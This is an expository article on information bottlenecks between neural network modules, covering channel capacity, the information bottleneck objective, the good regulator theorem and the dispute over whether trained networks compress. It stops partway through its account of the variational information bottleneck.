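# Information bottlenecks between neural network modules, and whether compression yields useful internal models

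## What a bottleneck between modules is, and how to tell whether it helped

A neural network is a program that computes with many simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Large networks usually consist of several parts, or modules, that pass their results to one another. An information bottleneck between modules is a connection too small to carry everything one module has computed. Engineers often accept this limit because it saves memory or computing time. Some researchers impose it on purpose because they expect it to make the network represent what matters about its subject, in a form that still works in new situations or that people can interpret.

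### A sender, a channel and a receiver

Suppose a machine plays a simple table game in which it moves a paddle to meet a rolling ball. A camera films the ball, and one network, the sender, turns each frame into a few numbers. A second network, the receiver, gets only those numbers and moves the paddle. Both networks are modules, meaning parts of a larger system that have their own parameters or state and receive information from elsewhere by an identifiable route. That route is the channel, and what passes along it on one occasion, here for one frame, is the message. A message may be a list of numbers (a vector), a code from a fixed list, a set of scores or a piece of text.

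The channel's capacity is the largest number of bits it can carry per message, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels in 256 shades of grey takes up 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768 bits. A channel of a few dozen bits cannot carry all of that, so the message must leave out the grain of the wood, the shadows and the camera's noise.

Little of the detail in the picture matters for the game. A few hidden quantities, the ball's position and velocity, account for nearly all the changes that do. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables. A representation that matches these variables and that the system uses to predict or act is an internal model of the table.

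### Why the number of neurons is not the number of bits

A layer's width, meaning the number of units it has, is a poor guide to its capacity. A single unit with a 32-bit output can take about four billion values, so in principle it can carry 32 bits. A choice among 512 codes carries 9 bits, because 2 to the power of 9 is 512. In the table game, 9 bits would be enough to identify one cell of a 32-by-16 grid.

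van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, give a case from the small end. They sent whole colour frames from a three-dimensional maze environment through three codes, each a choice among 512. That makes 27 bits per frame, less than one ordinary 32-bit number. The second network rebuilt recognisable rooms, with much of the layout in place, and filled in the textures by itself.

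A language model can reproduce a long text from a single vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, point out that 2,048 16-bit numbers could hold 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 128,256. To test how much a model can recover in practice, they froze the model, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned that vector until the model predicted the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

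Even so, the models used only a small fraction of the theoretical capacity. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B, whose input vectors have 2,048 numbers, reproduced 512 tokens of a book from a vector that supplied about 2,120 bits, some 6% of the ceiling. With random words, it reproduced only 316 tokens, though the vector supplied a similar amount of information (roughly 2,265 bits). Because the model can already predict much of an English sentence, it requires less information from the vector for each token of prose, so the number of tokens reproduced overstates how much information the vector carried.

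A claim that a channel was narrow therefore needs a figure in bits. The claim that the network compressed its input X is a further one, and means that the message T carries few bits about X. The usual measure is their mutual information, I(X;T), which is the number of bits we learn about one by knowing the other. A layer of five units may look narrow but lose almost nothing, and a layer of a thousand may carry messages that depend on only one feature of the input. Neither narrowness nor compression shows that the message is a useful internal model.

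Sometimes the intended limit never takes effect. Van den Oord and colleagues also tried a softened form of their codes, meant to harden into definite choices as training went on. The receiving network learned to invert the softening, so the signal was never restricted to the codes.

### Ways to limit a channel

Designers have seven main ways of making a channel small:

- They can give the sender's output layer few units.
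- They can add noise to each message, so that the receiver can tell apart only coarse differences.
- They can cut the number of links, so that each module hears from only a few others.
- They can make all modules share a small memory with a handful of slots, for which the modules compete.
- They can require every message to be a choice, or a short series of choices, from a codebook, which is a finite list of vectors that the network learns.
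- They can restrict the message to scores for concepts that people have named, such as "ball moving left".
- They can have one module write ordinary text and give the next module only that text.

Many systems combine several of these. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, for instance, adds codebooks to networks whose parts already have limited connections.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that a sender that can transmit only a little has to find the structure that matters. In the table game, a sender with 9 bits per frame can help the receiver only if most of those bits describe the ball. When it uses them to encode the wood grain, the paddle misses and training changes the sender. After enough games, the message should track the ball's position, and it should then work equally well on a table of another colour.

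Liu, Lamb and colleagues, in *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness*, collect three reasons from earlier work to expect bottlenecks between modules to improve generalisation. First, events in the world mostly involve a few variables at a time, so sparse communication may match how the data arose. Second, modules that specialised under limited communication should work better in new combinations than modules that all exchange information with each other. Third, a specialised module should need fewer examples to learn its task. These are reasons to try bottlenecks, but each could fail in practice.

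Liu and colleagues adopt the view that the best bottleneck is the tightest one that still lets the network reach its lowest training error. A tighter one removes information the task needs, so the hypothesis does not imply that narrower is always better. They add that the right tightness probably differs between inputs, since one image may contain two objects and another ten.

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of compression in representation learning, explains that a compressed message can never contain more information about the target than the original signal did. The receiver in the table game would therefore lose no information if it got the whole frame. If it plays better with 9 bits, the reason must be that the frame contained many misleading regularities it could learn, or that the short message made the useful one easier to find with the available training data.

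The rival expectation is that the sender drops needed information or encodes it in a form nobody can read. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) observe that one can always reduce the number of bits by throwing away details. The limit does not determine which details are lost. In their example, a transcript of speech contains far less information than the sound wave but keeps every word, while someone identifying the speaker needs quite different features of the same recording.

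An experiment with recorded speech shows how hard it can be to judge such a case. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on 109 speakers and compressed the recordings into a series of codes 64 times shorter than the sound wave. The rebuilt speech kept the words, but the sound wave and the rhythm and melody of the voice changed. They interpreted this as evidence that the network had discovered high-level content without any linguistic labels, which seems fair if the goal is transcription. If the goal were to judge whether a speaker is angry, the codes would have lost much of the relevant information. The receiving network also got the speaker's identity separately, so the codes didn't have to describe the voice to identify the speaker.

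The training objective matters as much as the size of the channel. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed that a network should pick a few elements out of a very large internal state and combine them into a statement about the world, which a second network could later check. He noted that if the selection is rewarded only for being predictable, the learner will always select something trivially predictable. In the table game, that might be the message that the table is still there. Bengio left open what the right objective would be, but suggested that the agent's actual reward might eventually serve as that objective.

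Another reason the packing is unreadable is that many training objectives push the network to use every bit it has. *IB-DRR* (2021), a paper on storing old training images as codes from a list of 512, reports an entropy, or average information per code, of about 8.6 bits out of a possible 9. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes an attempt to shorten similar code sequences with byte pair encoding, an algorithm that merges pairs of symbols that often occur together. On ordinary writing, the algorithm finds syllables and words. On the codes, it merged practically every possible pair before it found any longer unit, which suggests that there were few repeated patterns to exploit. Using nearly every available bit helps the network rebuild the input, but leaves a human reader with little of the redundancy that makes a language learnable.

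### Where the idea came from

Early work on neural networks often valued wide connections. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) attributed the power of massively parallel networks to the communication bandwidth between their elements, which lets much of the system's knowledge bear on a problem at once. The opposite idea, restricting communication with a bottleneck, has several origins.

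An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. By the 1990s theorists were adding up the bits needed to describe an autoencoder's code and its remaining error. The 1999 paper by Tishby and colleagues added a purpose for the code by asking for a short one that keeps information about a second, chosen variable. Shannon's theory of communication had deliberately left out the value of a message to its recipient. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) connected the method to the search for hidden variables, which is close to the modern hope for internal models.

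Another source of the idea is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed. In this theory, the mind contains many specialist processes that share a small store, and whatever enters the store goes out to all of them. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to neural networks in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. In their driving example, one specialist watches the lane markings, another steers, and an alarm about a child in the street has to override both. They argue that the store's limited capacity encourages modules to specialise, and that sharing it forces them to use a common format.

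The remaining model is human language, where a sentence that mentions only a handful of things often expresses a good prediction. *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Bengio (2021), gives the example "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", in which very few variables determine the outcome. Bengio suggests that discrete messages between modules might also make the modules interchangeable, much as one noun can replace another in a sentence. Researchers on language evolution add the idea of iterated learning, in which each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech, and patterns that are easy to learn from little evidence survive.

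### Four tests of a useful internal model

Success can mean several things, and experiments differ in which of them they measure. Four tests cover most of the ground.

A recovery test checks whether the true latent variables can be read from the message. The usual method is to train a small separate network, a readout, to compute (say) the ball's position from the message alone. The readout has to be weak, or it may itself compute what the experimenter then credits to the sender. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) uses a related procedure to test whether one part of a network can do a sub-task, recognising a digit, by itself. After training the network on the main task, the experimenters freeze it, retrain only the connections from a five-neuron layer to the output, and record the accuracy. The bottleneck is used here for measurement, and it mainly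 restricts what is easy to read out, since a digit takes under four bits and five real-valued neurons can hold far more.

Causal use means that changing the message changes behaviour accordingly. If the message contains the ball's position and someone moves that position further left, the paddle should go further left.

Transfer is the receiver's ability to handle cases it wasn't trained on, such as a faster ball or a differently lit table. The harder form is out-of-distribution generalisation, where the new cases differ systematically from the training data.

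A message is legible if people can read it correctly, and good cooperation between agents doesn't guarantee this. Agents can cooperate well using one-hot tokens, which are arbitrary symbols with none closer to any other, but *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that such tokens hinder understanding without prior practice. The paper also reports that when agents placed tokens in a learned space, tokens with related meanings clustered, and people understood the unlabelled messages better than one-hot ones.

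A message can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the sender in the table game transmits only "left", "right" or "stay". Anyone can read these words, and changing the word changes the paddle's movement, so the message passes the tests for legibility and causal use. But nobody can recover the ball's position from it, and if the paddle moves to the opposite side of the table, the old commands send it the wrong way. If the sender instead transmits exact coordinates and the receiver ignores one of them, both can be recovered, but the ignored one fails the test for causal use.

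Kuratov and colleagues tested vectors that hold whole texts, and counted a text as recovered when the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens, with the correct preceding text supplied at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that standard too lenient. In their runs with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 99.96% when the correct preceding text was supplied, but only about 40% when the model had to write the text out unaided, because an error among the first tokens spoils everything after it. So they lengthened each text one token at a time and continued only while the model reproduced it perfectly. With this method, the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector without a mistake.

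That result could hardly be better for recovering the text. They then tested such vectors on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the right continuation of a passage from four options. For each question, they made a vector that reproduced the passage and placed it in front of the passage. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, although a random vector in the same position did almost no harm.

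The model could still see the original passage, so the experiment measures how much the vector interferes. It doesn't measure how well a model could manage with the vector alone. Each vector also came from a separate search for its text rather than from a trained sender. The vectors are still a clear example of perfect recovery without transfer to a second task.

The same experiment shows why intervention is needed to test whether a model causally uses a vector. The vector drew 20 to 60% of the model's attention in some layers, so those layers looked like the cause of the drop in HellaSwag accuracy. Tarasov and colleagues blocked the model's access to the vector layer by layer. Blocking access in the late layers, where attention to the vector was heaviest, changed little. Blocking it in the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy to its original level, but the model could no longer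 reproduce the text.

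## What theory says a compressed message should keep

A limit on bits determines how much the sender must leave out, but deciding what to leave out requires a measure of how much each detail matters. Shannon's theory of lossy compression uses a distortion function, which assigns a penalty to every way a message can misrepresent the original. Someone has to specify that function first, and Tishby and colleagues object that an arbitrary function amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. They instead choose a second variable, Y, and count information about the input X as relevant only so far as it helps to predict Y. In the table game, X is the camera frame and Y might be the side of the table that the ball will reach.

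### The information bottleneck objective

The sender is a rule, p(t|x), that gives the probability of each message t for each input x. The rule can include randomness, but it can use only x. If it could also use Y, it could simply transmit Y, and the problem would be trivial. Because the rule uses only x, I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

Among all senders that keep a given amount of information about Y, we want the one that keeps the fewest bits about X. The standard way to solve a constrained problem like this is to put a price on the constraint, here called β, and combine everything into one quantity. The best sender minimises

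I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures everything the message reveals about the input X, including both the wood grain and the ball. The second measures what the message reveals about Y and is subtracted, so revealing more about Y lowers the total being minimized. β sets the trade-off between the two terms. At β = 5, one bit about Y justifies including up to five bits about X.

At β = 0, the objective gives no weight to information about Y, so every input gets the same message. This remains the best policy up to β = 1, because a message made from X alone never has more bits about Y than about X, so the reward for bits about Y can't exceed the penalty for bits about X. Larger values of β justify finer distinctions.

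Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best sender:

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) × exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the best prediction of Y from the input with the prediction the receiver can make from the message. Z only scales the probabilities so they add up to one. An input is most likely to get a message that leads to a similar prediction of Y, and a higher β makes the matching stricter. Two frames that look nothing alike should get the same message if they imply the same thing about Y.

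The equation is circular because the receiver's prediction depends on which inputs the sender assigns to each message. Tishby and colleagues solve it by recomputing the sender's assignments, the message frequencies and the receiver's predictions in turn until they stop changing.

A sufficient statistic for Y is a function of X that keeps all of I(X;Y). This older idea from statistics sits at the far end of the trade-off. The whole frame is sufficient but wasteful. A minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest one, and we can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. When there are few possible inputs, we can find it by grouping those that give the same probabilities for Y, but in realistic data hardly any two inputs match exactly. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe the bottleneck method as the practical relaxation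 of this idea, in which the message may be random and may keep only part of the relevant information.

### One bit out of three

Suppose X consists of three fair coin flips, A, B and C, so it contains three bits. Y is the exclusive-or of A and B, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The table compares five messages at β = 2.

| Message | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − 2 I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
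| The same symbol every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether A and B differ | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last message is the best choice because it is the minimal sufficient statistic and predicts Y perfectly. Sending A alone takes just as many bits but is useless for predicting Y, because when A is heads, Y's two values are still equally likely.

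In the recovery test, a readout that tries to recover A from the message "they differ" will be right half the time, because heads–tails and tails–heads are equally likely. It will do no better on B or C. Three latent variables generated the input, and the best possible message reveals none of them individually. This happens even when training succeeds, because the message keeps exactly what is needed to answer one question.

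The objective also doesn't depend on how the sender encodes its message. A sender limited to two bits could transmit A and B, A and whether the two differ, or an arbitrary numbering of the four combinations, and all of these score the same. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby use this property to compare layers whose neurons encode quite different features. They also note that, as a result, mutual information alone can't distinguish a simple rule from one that assigns answers to inputs almost at random. So we shouldn't expect this objective to produce legible messages unless something else favours them.

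The example is unusual because Y depends on the coins without any noise, so the best sender transmits nothing below β = 1 and the whole bit above it. With noise, the amount sent increases more gradually with β. If Y is wrong one time in ten, the full bit provides only about 0.53 bits of information about Y. The best sender then transmits nothing until β reaches about 1.56, and just above that value it sends a noisy version of the bit. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) describes the same pattern for physical systems, where nothing passes at low β and the message begins to depend on the system's state as β rises.

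### When the sender does not know the question

Suppose the receiver draws a question only after the message has arrived. Half the time it must say whether A and B differ, and half the time it must give the value of A. Perfect answers now require two bits instead of one, and from those two bits the receiver can also work out B. Adding "What is B?" to the list therefore doesn't lengthen the message, while adding "What is C?" lengthens it to three bits, the whole input. The length depends on how many situations the sender must tell apart for the receiver to answer every question, and several questions may rely on the same distinctions.

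This only holds if the receiver has to be right every time. A sender with one bit can send whether the coins differ and let the receiver guess A, which scores 75% on average if the two questions are equally common. If only one question in ten is about A, the average score rises to 95%. A designer who penalizes each bit sent may therefore find it best to leave out coin A and let the receiver guess on the rare question.

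Real senders also get imperfect information about their subject. Suppose the camera gives four equally common readings. The first is a bright frame and the second is a dim one, and the ball goes left 90% of the time after either. It goes left 60% of the time after the third reading and 20% after the fourth. Once the message is sent, the receiver can buy a ticket that pays one coin if the ball goes left, and it should buy whenever the price is below the chance of winning.

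If the price is always 0.5, the sender only has to separate the fourth reading from the rest, which takes 0.81 bits on average. If the price may be 0.4 or 0.7, the receiver also has to distinguish a 90% chance from a 60% chance, so the sender needs three messages, or 1.5 bits. The sender can still merge the bright frame with the dim one, because the difference between them doesn't affect the right decision at any ticket price. The message then keeps only the posterior probability, which is the chance that the ball goes left given what the camera recorded. The receiver can use it to respond correctly even to a price nobody planned for, such as 0.85.

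### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The ticket game is a small case of a general result about control. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, such as a thermostat or the receiver with its paddle. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and says people still dispute whether that paper shows what its title claims.

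John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains what the original proof establishes. Conant and Ashby define success as making the outcome as predictable as possible, and they implicitly assume that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly. If the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable overall by always choosing the more common of the two. So in the best case the state determines the outcome, and a regulator without needless randomness always responds to the same state in the same way.

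That is a very weak sense of "model". As Wentworth points out, a device that copies its input to its output would qualify. The measure of success is also odd, because a regulator that reliably produces the same bad outcome gets a perfect score.

Wentworth first replaces predictability with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, and lets the regulator see only imperfect data about the state. The simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior over states and acted on that. It may not actually calculate a posterior, since a lookup table from camera readings to paddle movements could behave the same way without representing the ball anywhere.

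To show that the regulator must actually store a model, he adds a bottleneck in time. Data about the system arrive first, and the regulator keeps a summary, M, and loses the rest. Then a second piece of information arrives and settles which game it is playing, much as the ticket price did. Only then does it act. The result depends on four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to carry the first part forward until it acts.
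- The summary contains as little information as possible without any loss of performance.
- The possible games are rich enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one game has a different best strategy under each.

The proof shows that summaries and posteriors match one to one. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision in every game. Storing a difference between them would use information for no gain, which the third condition rules out. If the posteriors differ, the fourth condition guarantees a game in which the two sets require different actions. A regulator with the same summary for both would act the same way and be wrong for at least one of them, so the summaries must differ.

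This is the best theoretical support for the hypothesis that bottlenecks produce internal models. The variety of games forces the summary to distinguish all the posteriors, and the limit on storage removes everything else. Without that limit, the regulator could keep the raw frame, from which the posterior could be calculated, without having calculated it already.

Richens and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves, however much it can store. If they are right, a system doesn't need a narrow channel to acquire a model of the world. A narrow channel might still affect whether the model sits in one identifiable place, free of other detail, which matters to someone who wants to read the message.

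Wentworth's result applies only when all his conditions hold, and several usually fail in trained networks. A trained network is only approximately optimal, and the 95% score in the coin game shows how much a nearly optimal sender may omit. Many tasks are also narrow. A receiver that only moves a paddle at one end of the table may need only "left", "right" and "stay". And a system that receives everything at once and acts immediately has nothing to carry forward, so it can map its input directly to an action.

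Even when all four conditions hold, the summary is equivalent to the posterior only up to relabelling. The theorem allows any code that gives different posteriors different messages, including one in which no part of the message corresponds to the ball's position. The posterior also depends on the conditions under which the system learned. In the ticket game, the sender merged the bright and dim frames because both meant 90%. If a new lamp makes dim frames unreliable, this compression causes a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation, because the receiver can't tell from the message which frame the camera saw and so can't adjust.

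Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform their tasks with no visible model, which seem to contradict the 1970 paper. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment. This result covers far more systems than Wentworth's theorem, but it concerns only what an observer may attribute to an agent, so it gives no reason to expect that a probe would find those beliefs in a particular message.

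### Compression in ordinary networks

The theory so far describes ideal senders. Researchers have disputed since 2017 whether ordinary training, with no bottleneck imposed, produces anything like them. That year, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated each layer of a network as a message T and plotted I(T;Y) against I(X;T) over the course of training, on a graph they called the information plane.

The input in their task was 12 binary digits representing points on a sphere, which gives 4,096 patterns, few enough to count them all. The correct yes-or-no answer didn't change when the sphere was rotated, so the patterns fell into 64 groups, and knowing a pattern's group was enough to give the answer. A perfect summary therefore needs at most 6 bits of information, compared with 12 in the input. They trained networks with up to seven hidden layers, whose widths shrank from 12 units to 2, from 50 random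 starting points. The units used the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In the first and shorter one, the layers gained information about the answer. In the second, which took up most of the training, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches of examples. They believed that this compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit. Their experiment shows that compression, by their measure, occurred in networks that learned the task. But they didn't prevent the compression to see whether the networks then generalised worse, so the experiment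 doesn't show that compression reduces overfitting.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code. When they changed only the activation function, from tanh to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the compression phase disappeared. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it is far more common in practice. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and with other ways of estimating the information.

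Saxe and colleagues use a single unit to show why a tanh network can seem to compress. They multiply a random input by a weight, pass it through tanh and sort the output into 30 bins. When the weight is small, all the outputs are near zero and fall into a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly all the outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about one bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so a tanh network will seem to learn first and compress later. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its large outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows.

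They also tested the causal claims directly. Training on the full set of examples at every step, which removes the random jitter, produced comparable compression. Deep networks without nonlinearity, for which they could calculate the information exactly, didn't compress during training in the setting they examined. Across their experiments, some networks generalised without compressing, and others compressed without generalising. These interventions refute the general claim that compression explains generalisation.

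One of their results gives the hypothesis some support. When some inputs were relevant to the task and others were noise, the hidden layers lost information about the noise, even while their total information about the input increased. This loss happened as they learned the task, not in a separate phase. The result is somewhat encouraging for a designer who wants a network to ignore wood grain, though total I(X;T) would be the wrong thing to measure.

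A deeper problem is that the disputed quantity, I(X;T), may not be well defined. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) summarises an argument by Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) that I(X;T) is either constant or infinite in a network that adds no noise, so it can't fall. In the example with 4,096 patterns, as long as no two patterns produce exactly the same activations, the layer identifies the pattern completely, and I(X;T) stays at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. With continuous inputs, it is infinite. The fall that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured came from the bins used in the measurement, which were not part of the network.

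Binned information does reflect how closely the activations cluster. But its value depends on the size of the bins, and Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, yet get different scores. The objection doesn't apply to channels that are noisy or use a finite set of codes, because the limit on information is part of those systems. The variational bottleneck, for example, adds noise to the message so that a designer can control during training how much information it carries.

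### From short messages to small errors

A counting argument suggests that a lower I(X;T) should reduce errors on new cases. If the answer is yes or no and the message can take K values, the receiver is a table with K entries, and there are 2^K possible tables. In the coin example, a receiver that gets only the useful bit has 4 possible tables, while one that gets all three coins has 256 and needs more examples to eliminate the wrong ones. Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) proved a bound that relates the information in a representation to the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data.

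The counting argument doesn't rule out memorisation. A sender that has memorised the training examples could look up each answer and transmit it as one bit. The message would be as short as possible and the training score perfect, but the system would fail on any input it hadn't seen. A guarantee for trained networks must therefore also account for how much the sender has absorbed from its training examples. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement*, measure compression as information in the weights, which Saxe and colleagues mention as a way to avoid the problem of infinite values. When Achille and Soatto trained networks on random labels with a penalty on that information, they found the sharp switch between underfitting and overfitting that their theory predicted. Because they controlled the penalty, this is causal evidence, but it concerns limits on what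 a network remembers of its training data, not on what one module sends another.

Kawaguchi's result is also only an upper bound, so low information guarantees a small generalisation gap, but high information doesn't imply a large one. This is consistent with the ReLU networks that generalised without compressing. The bound supports the view that compression is one way to control error, but it can't show that the networks people train succeed for that reason.

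Westphal and colleagues try to rescue the compression account by changing the quantity it relies on. They start from synergy, the information that several features provide together and none provides alone. Their standard example is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, because neither coin alone provides any information about the result, which the two together determine. They measure synergy as the information that all the features provide about Y, minus an average over the features. The term averaged for each feature is the information it provides about Y alone plus the information all the others provide without it. With coins A and B, the synergy is one bit when Y is their exclusive-or and zero when Y is simply A. One quirk of the measure is that adding an irrelevant coin C to the inputs lowers the synergy of the same exclusive-or to two thirds of a bit.

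The generalised objective rewards information that the network's output shares with the correct answer, and penalises information that single features, or all features but one, supply about correct predictions. During ordinary training, the penalty term rose and then fell with all five activation functions tested, whereas the original measure showed compression only with tanh. Image classifiers of four depths gave a similar result, though the first phase was less distinct in the smallest.

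In a separate test with image classifiers of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, they estimated synergy, or how strongly the predictions depended on interactions between the picture and random crops and flips. Networks with more synergy tended to have smaller gaps between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79. Depth changed along with synergy, so the correlation doesn't show that synergy caused the smaller gaps. Their theoretical argument compares functions that have equal total information about the data and the noise, a condition they say can "crudely be thought of as" equal training accuracy.

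A compression phase in the new quantity also doesn't settle the old dispute, because the quantity's penalty concerns the relation between input features and the final output, and can fall without any hidden layer discarding anything. Westphal and colleagues also estimate it with bins, and for the image classifiers they first reduced each picture to 50 components. A measure that favours synergy may favour good predictions while making the input features harder to recover, which is a problem for anyone who wants readable internal models. In the exclusive-or, the purest case of synergy, the best message hides every feature that went into it.

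### Compression in large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied this question in large language models. The input X is the text up to a given point, and Y is the text that follows. They couldn't calculate the information for every possible text, so they used stretches of one to four tokens on each side. They reduced each activation to its direction, compared that direction with 100 random reference directions, and recorded how the activations were distributed among them. They used these distributions to estimate how much information a whole model's activations carry about the input and how much they carry about the text that follows. They then divided the second estimate by the first to measure how well the model compresses.

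Conklin and colleagues applied it to OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish copies saved during training. The version with 7 billion parameters first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the input, switching as its prediction error began to level off. The 32-billion version did the same. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from good compression. Size can't be the whole explanation, because in Pythia, a family trained on about 7.5% as much text, a 1.4-billion model did compress while a 6.9-billion model was still expanding. They suggest that compression depends on the model's size relative to the complexity of its data.

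They then compared 47 openly available models on six benchmarks that cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. With single tokens as the unit, information about the following text alone didn't predict the average score. Models with less information about the input tended to score better (a correlation of −0.38), and the ratio was a stronger predictor (0.52). The best predictor was how much information the activations carried about which of two answers human raters had preferred (0.76). The ratio didn't predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark alone (0.07).

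These are correlations among finished models that differ in data, training method and much else. Conklin and colleagues also report correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, which addresses one of the obvious alternative explanations, but they didn't train matched models to compress more or less. We can't tell from these correlations whether compression improves a model or whether better training produces both compression and a better model.

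The claim that the models come close to optimal compression also needs care. Conklin and colleagues couldn't compute the true limit for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens, so they assumed a straight line on which every bit about the input yields one bit about the output. They acknowledge that the real limit may be stricter. The line is guaranteed to be a limit only if the message comes from X alone. That condition isn't met when X is a single token, because a model's activations also depend on earlier text. With four-token stretches, some models appeared to cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

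The objection about bins also applies here, because the 100 reference directions are part of the measurement. Conklin and colleagues partly answer it. They also found the two phases with 50 directions and on two other collections of text, and they claim only that the estimates allow comparisons between models. Nobody had narrowed a channel in these models, and the measurements don't show which facts about the world the activations represent. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved copy to keep, but they leave testing this to future work.

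## Narrow and noisy layers

Most bottlenecks inside neural networks are layers of continuous numbers. A designer can restrict such a layer by giving it fewer units or by adding noise to its output. Only noise sets a definite limit in bits, and only if the size of the signal is also limited.

### What width limits

Suppose the sender in the table game turns ten measurements into three numbers, each a weighted sum of the ten. If the measurements change without changing any of the three sums, the receiver can't detect the change. The layer therefore removes seven of the ten directions in which the input can vary. The receiver still gets the three sums with unlimited precision, so for continuous measurements I(X;T) is infinite with three units, just as it is with ten.

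*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that with continuous inputs and sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU activations, the bottleneck objective is infinite for almost every choice of weights, so training cannot minimise it.

Width still matters in practice. When Kuratov and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 16 adjustable vectors instead of one, it reproduced 7,168 tokens instead of 512. The receiving model matters too, since Pythia-2.8b, although larger, reproduced only 128 tokens from one vector.

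### What noise limits

Let S be the variance of the signal across inputs and N the variance of the noise added to it. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), one unit can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

A unit with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 can carry at most ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. A third bit requires a ratio of 63 and a fourth requires 255, so each extra bit takes about four times the signal power. Ten independent units with a ratio of 15 can carry at most 20 bits.

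In the table game, identifying one of 32 columns takes 5 bits and one of 16 rows takes 4. One unit could carry the column with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,023, and another could carry the row with a ratio of 255. The receiver would still sometimes get the wrong cell, because noise can push a value across a boundary. Engineers approach capacity with almost no errors by spreading data over many messages, but a network that must act on each frame can't do that.

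The formula also assumes a limit on S. If the sender can multiply its outputs by a thousand, the noise becomes negligible, so adding noise alone does not limit the channel.

### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, solved this by letting the network choose its own signal and noise levels and charging it for the information they allow through. Training repeats four steps:

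1. For each unit, the sender computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from the input.
2. The program draws a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit sends z = μ + σε.
3. The receiver uses the message to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is higher the less probability the correct answer got.
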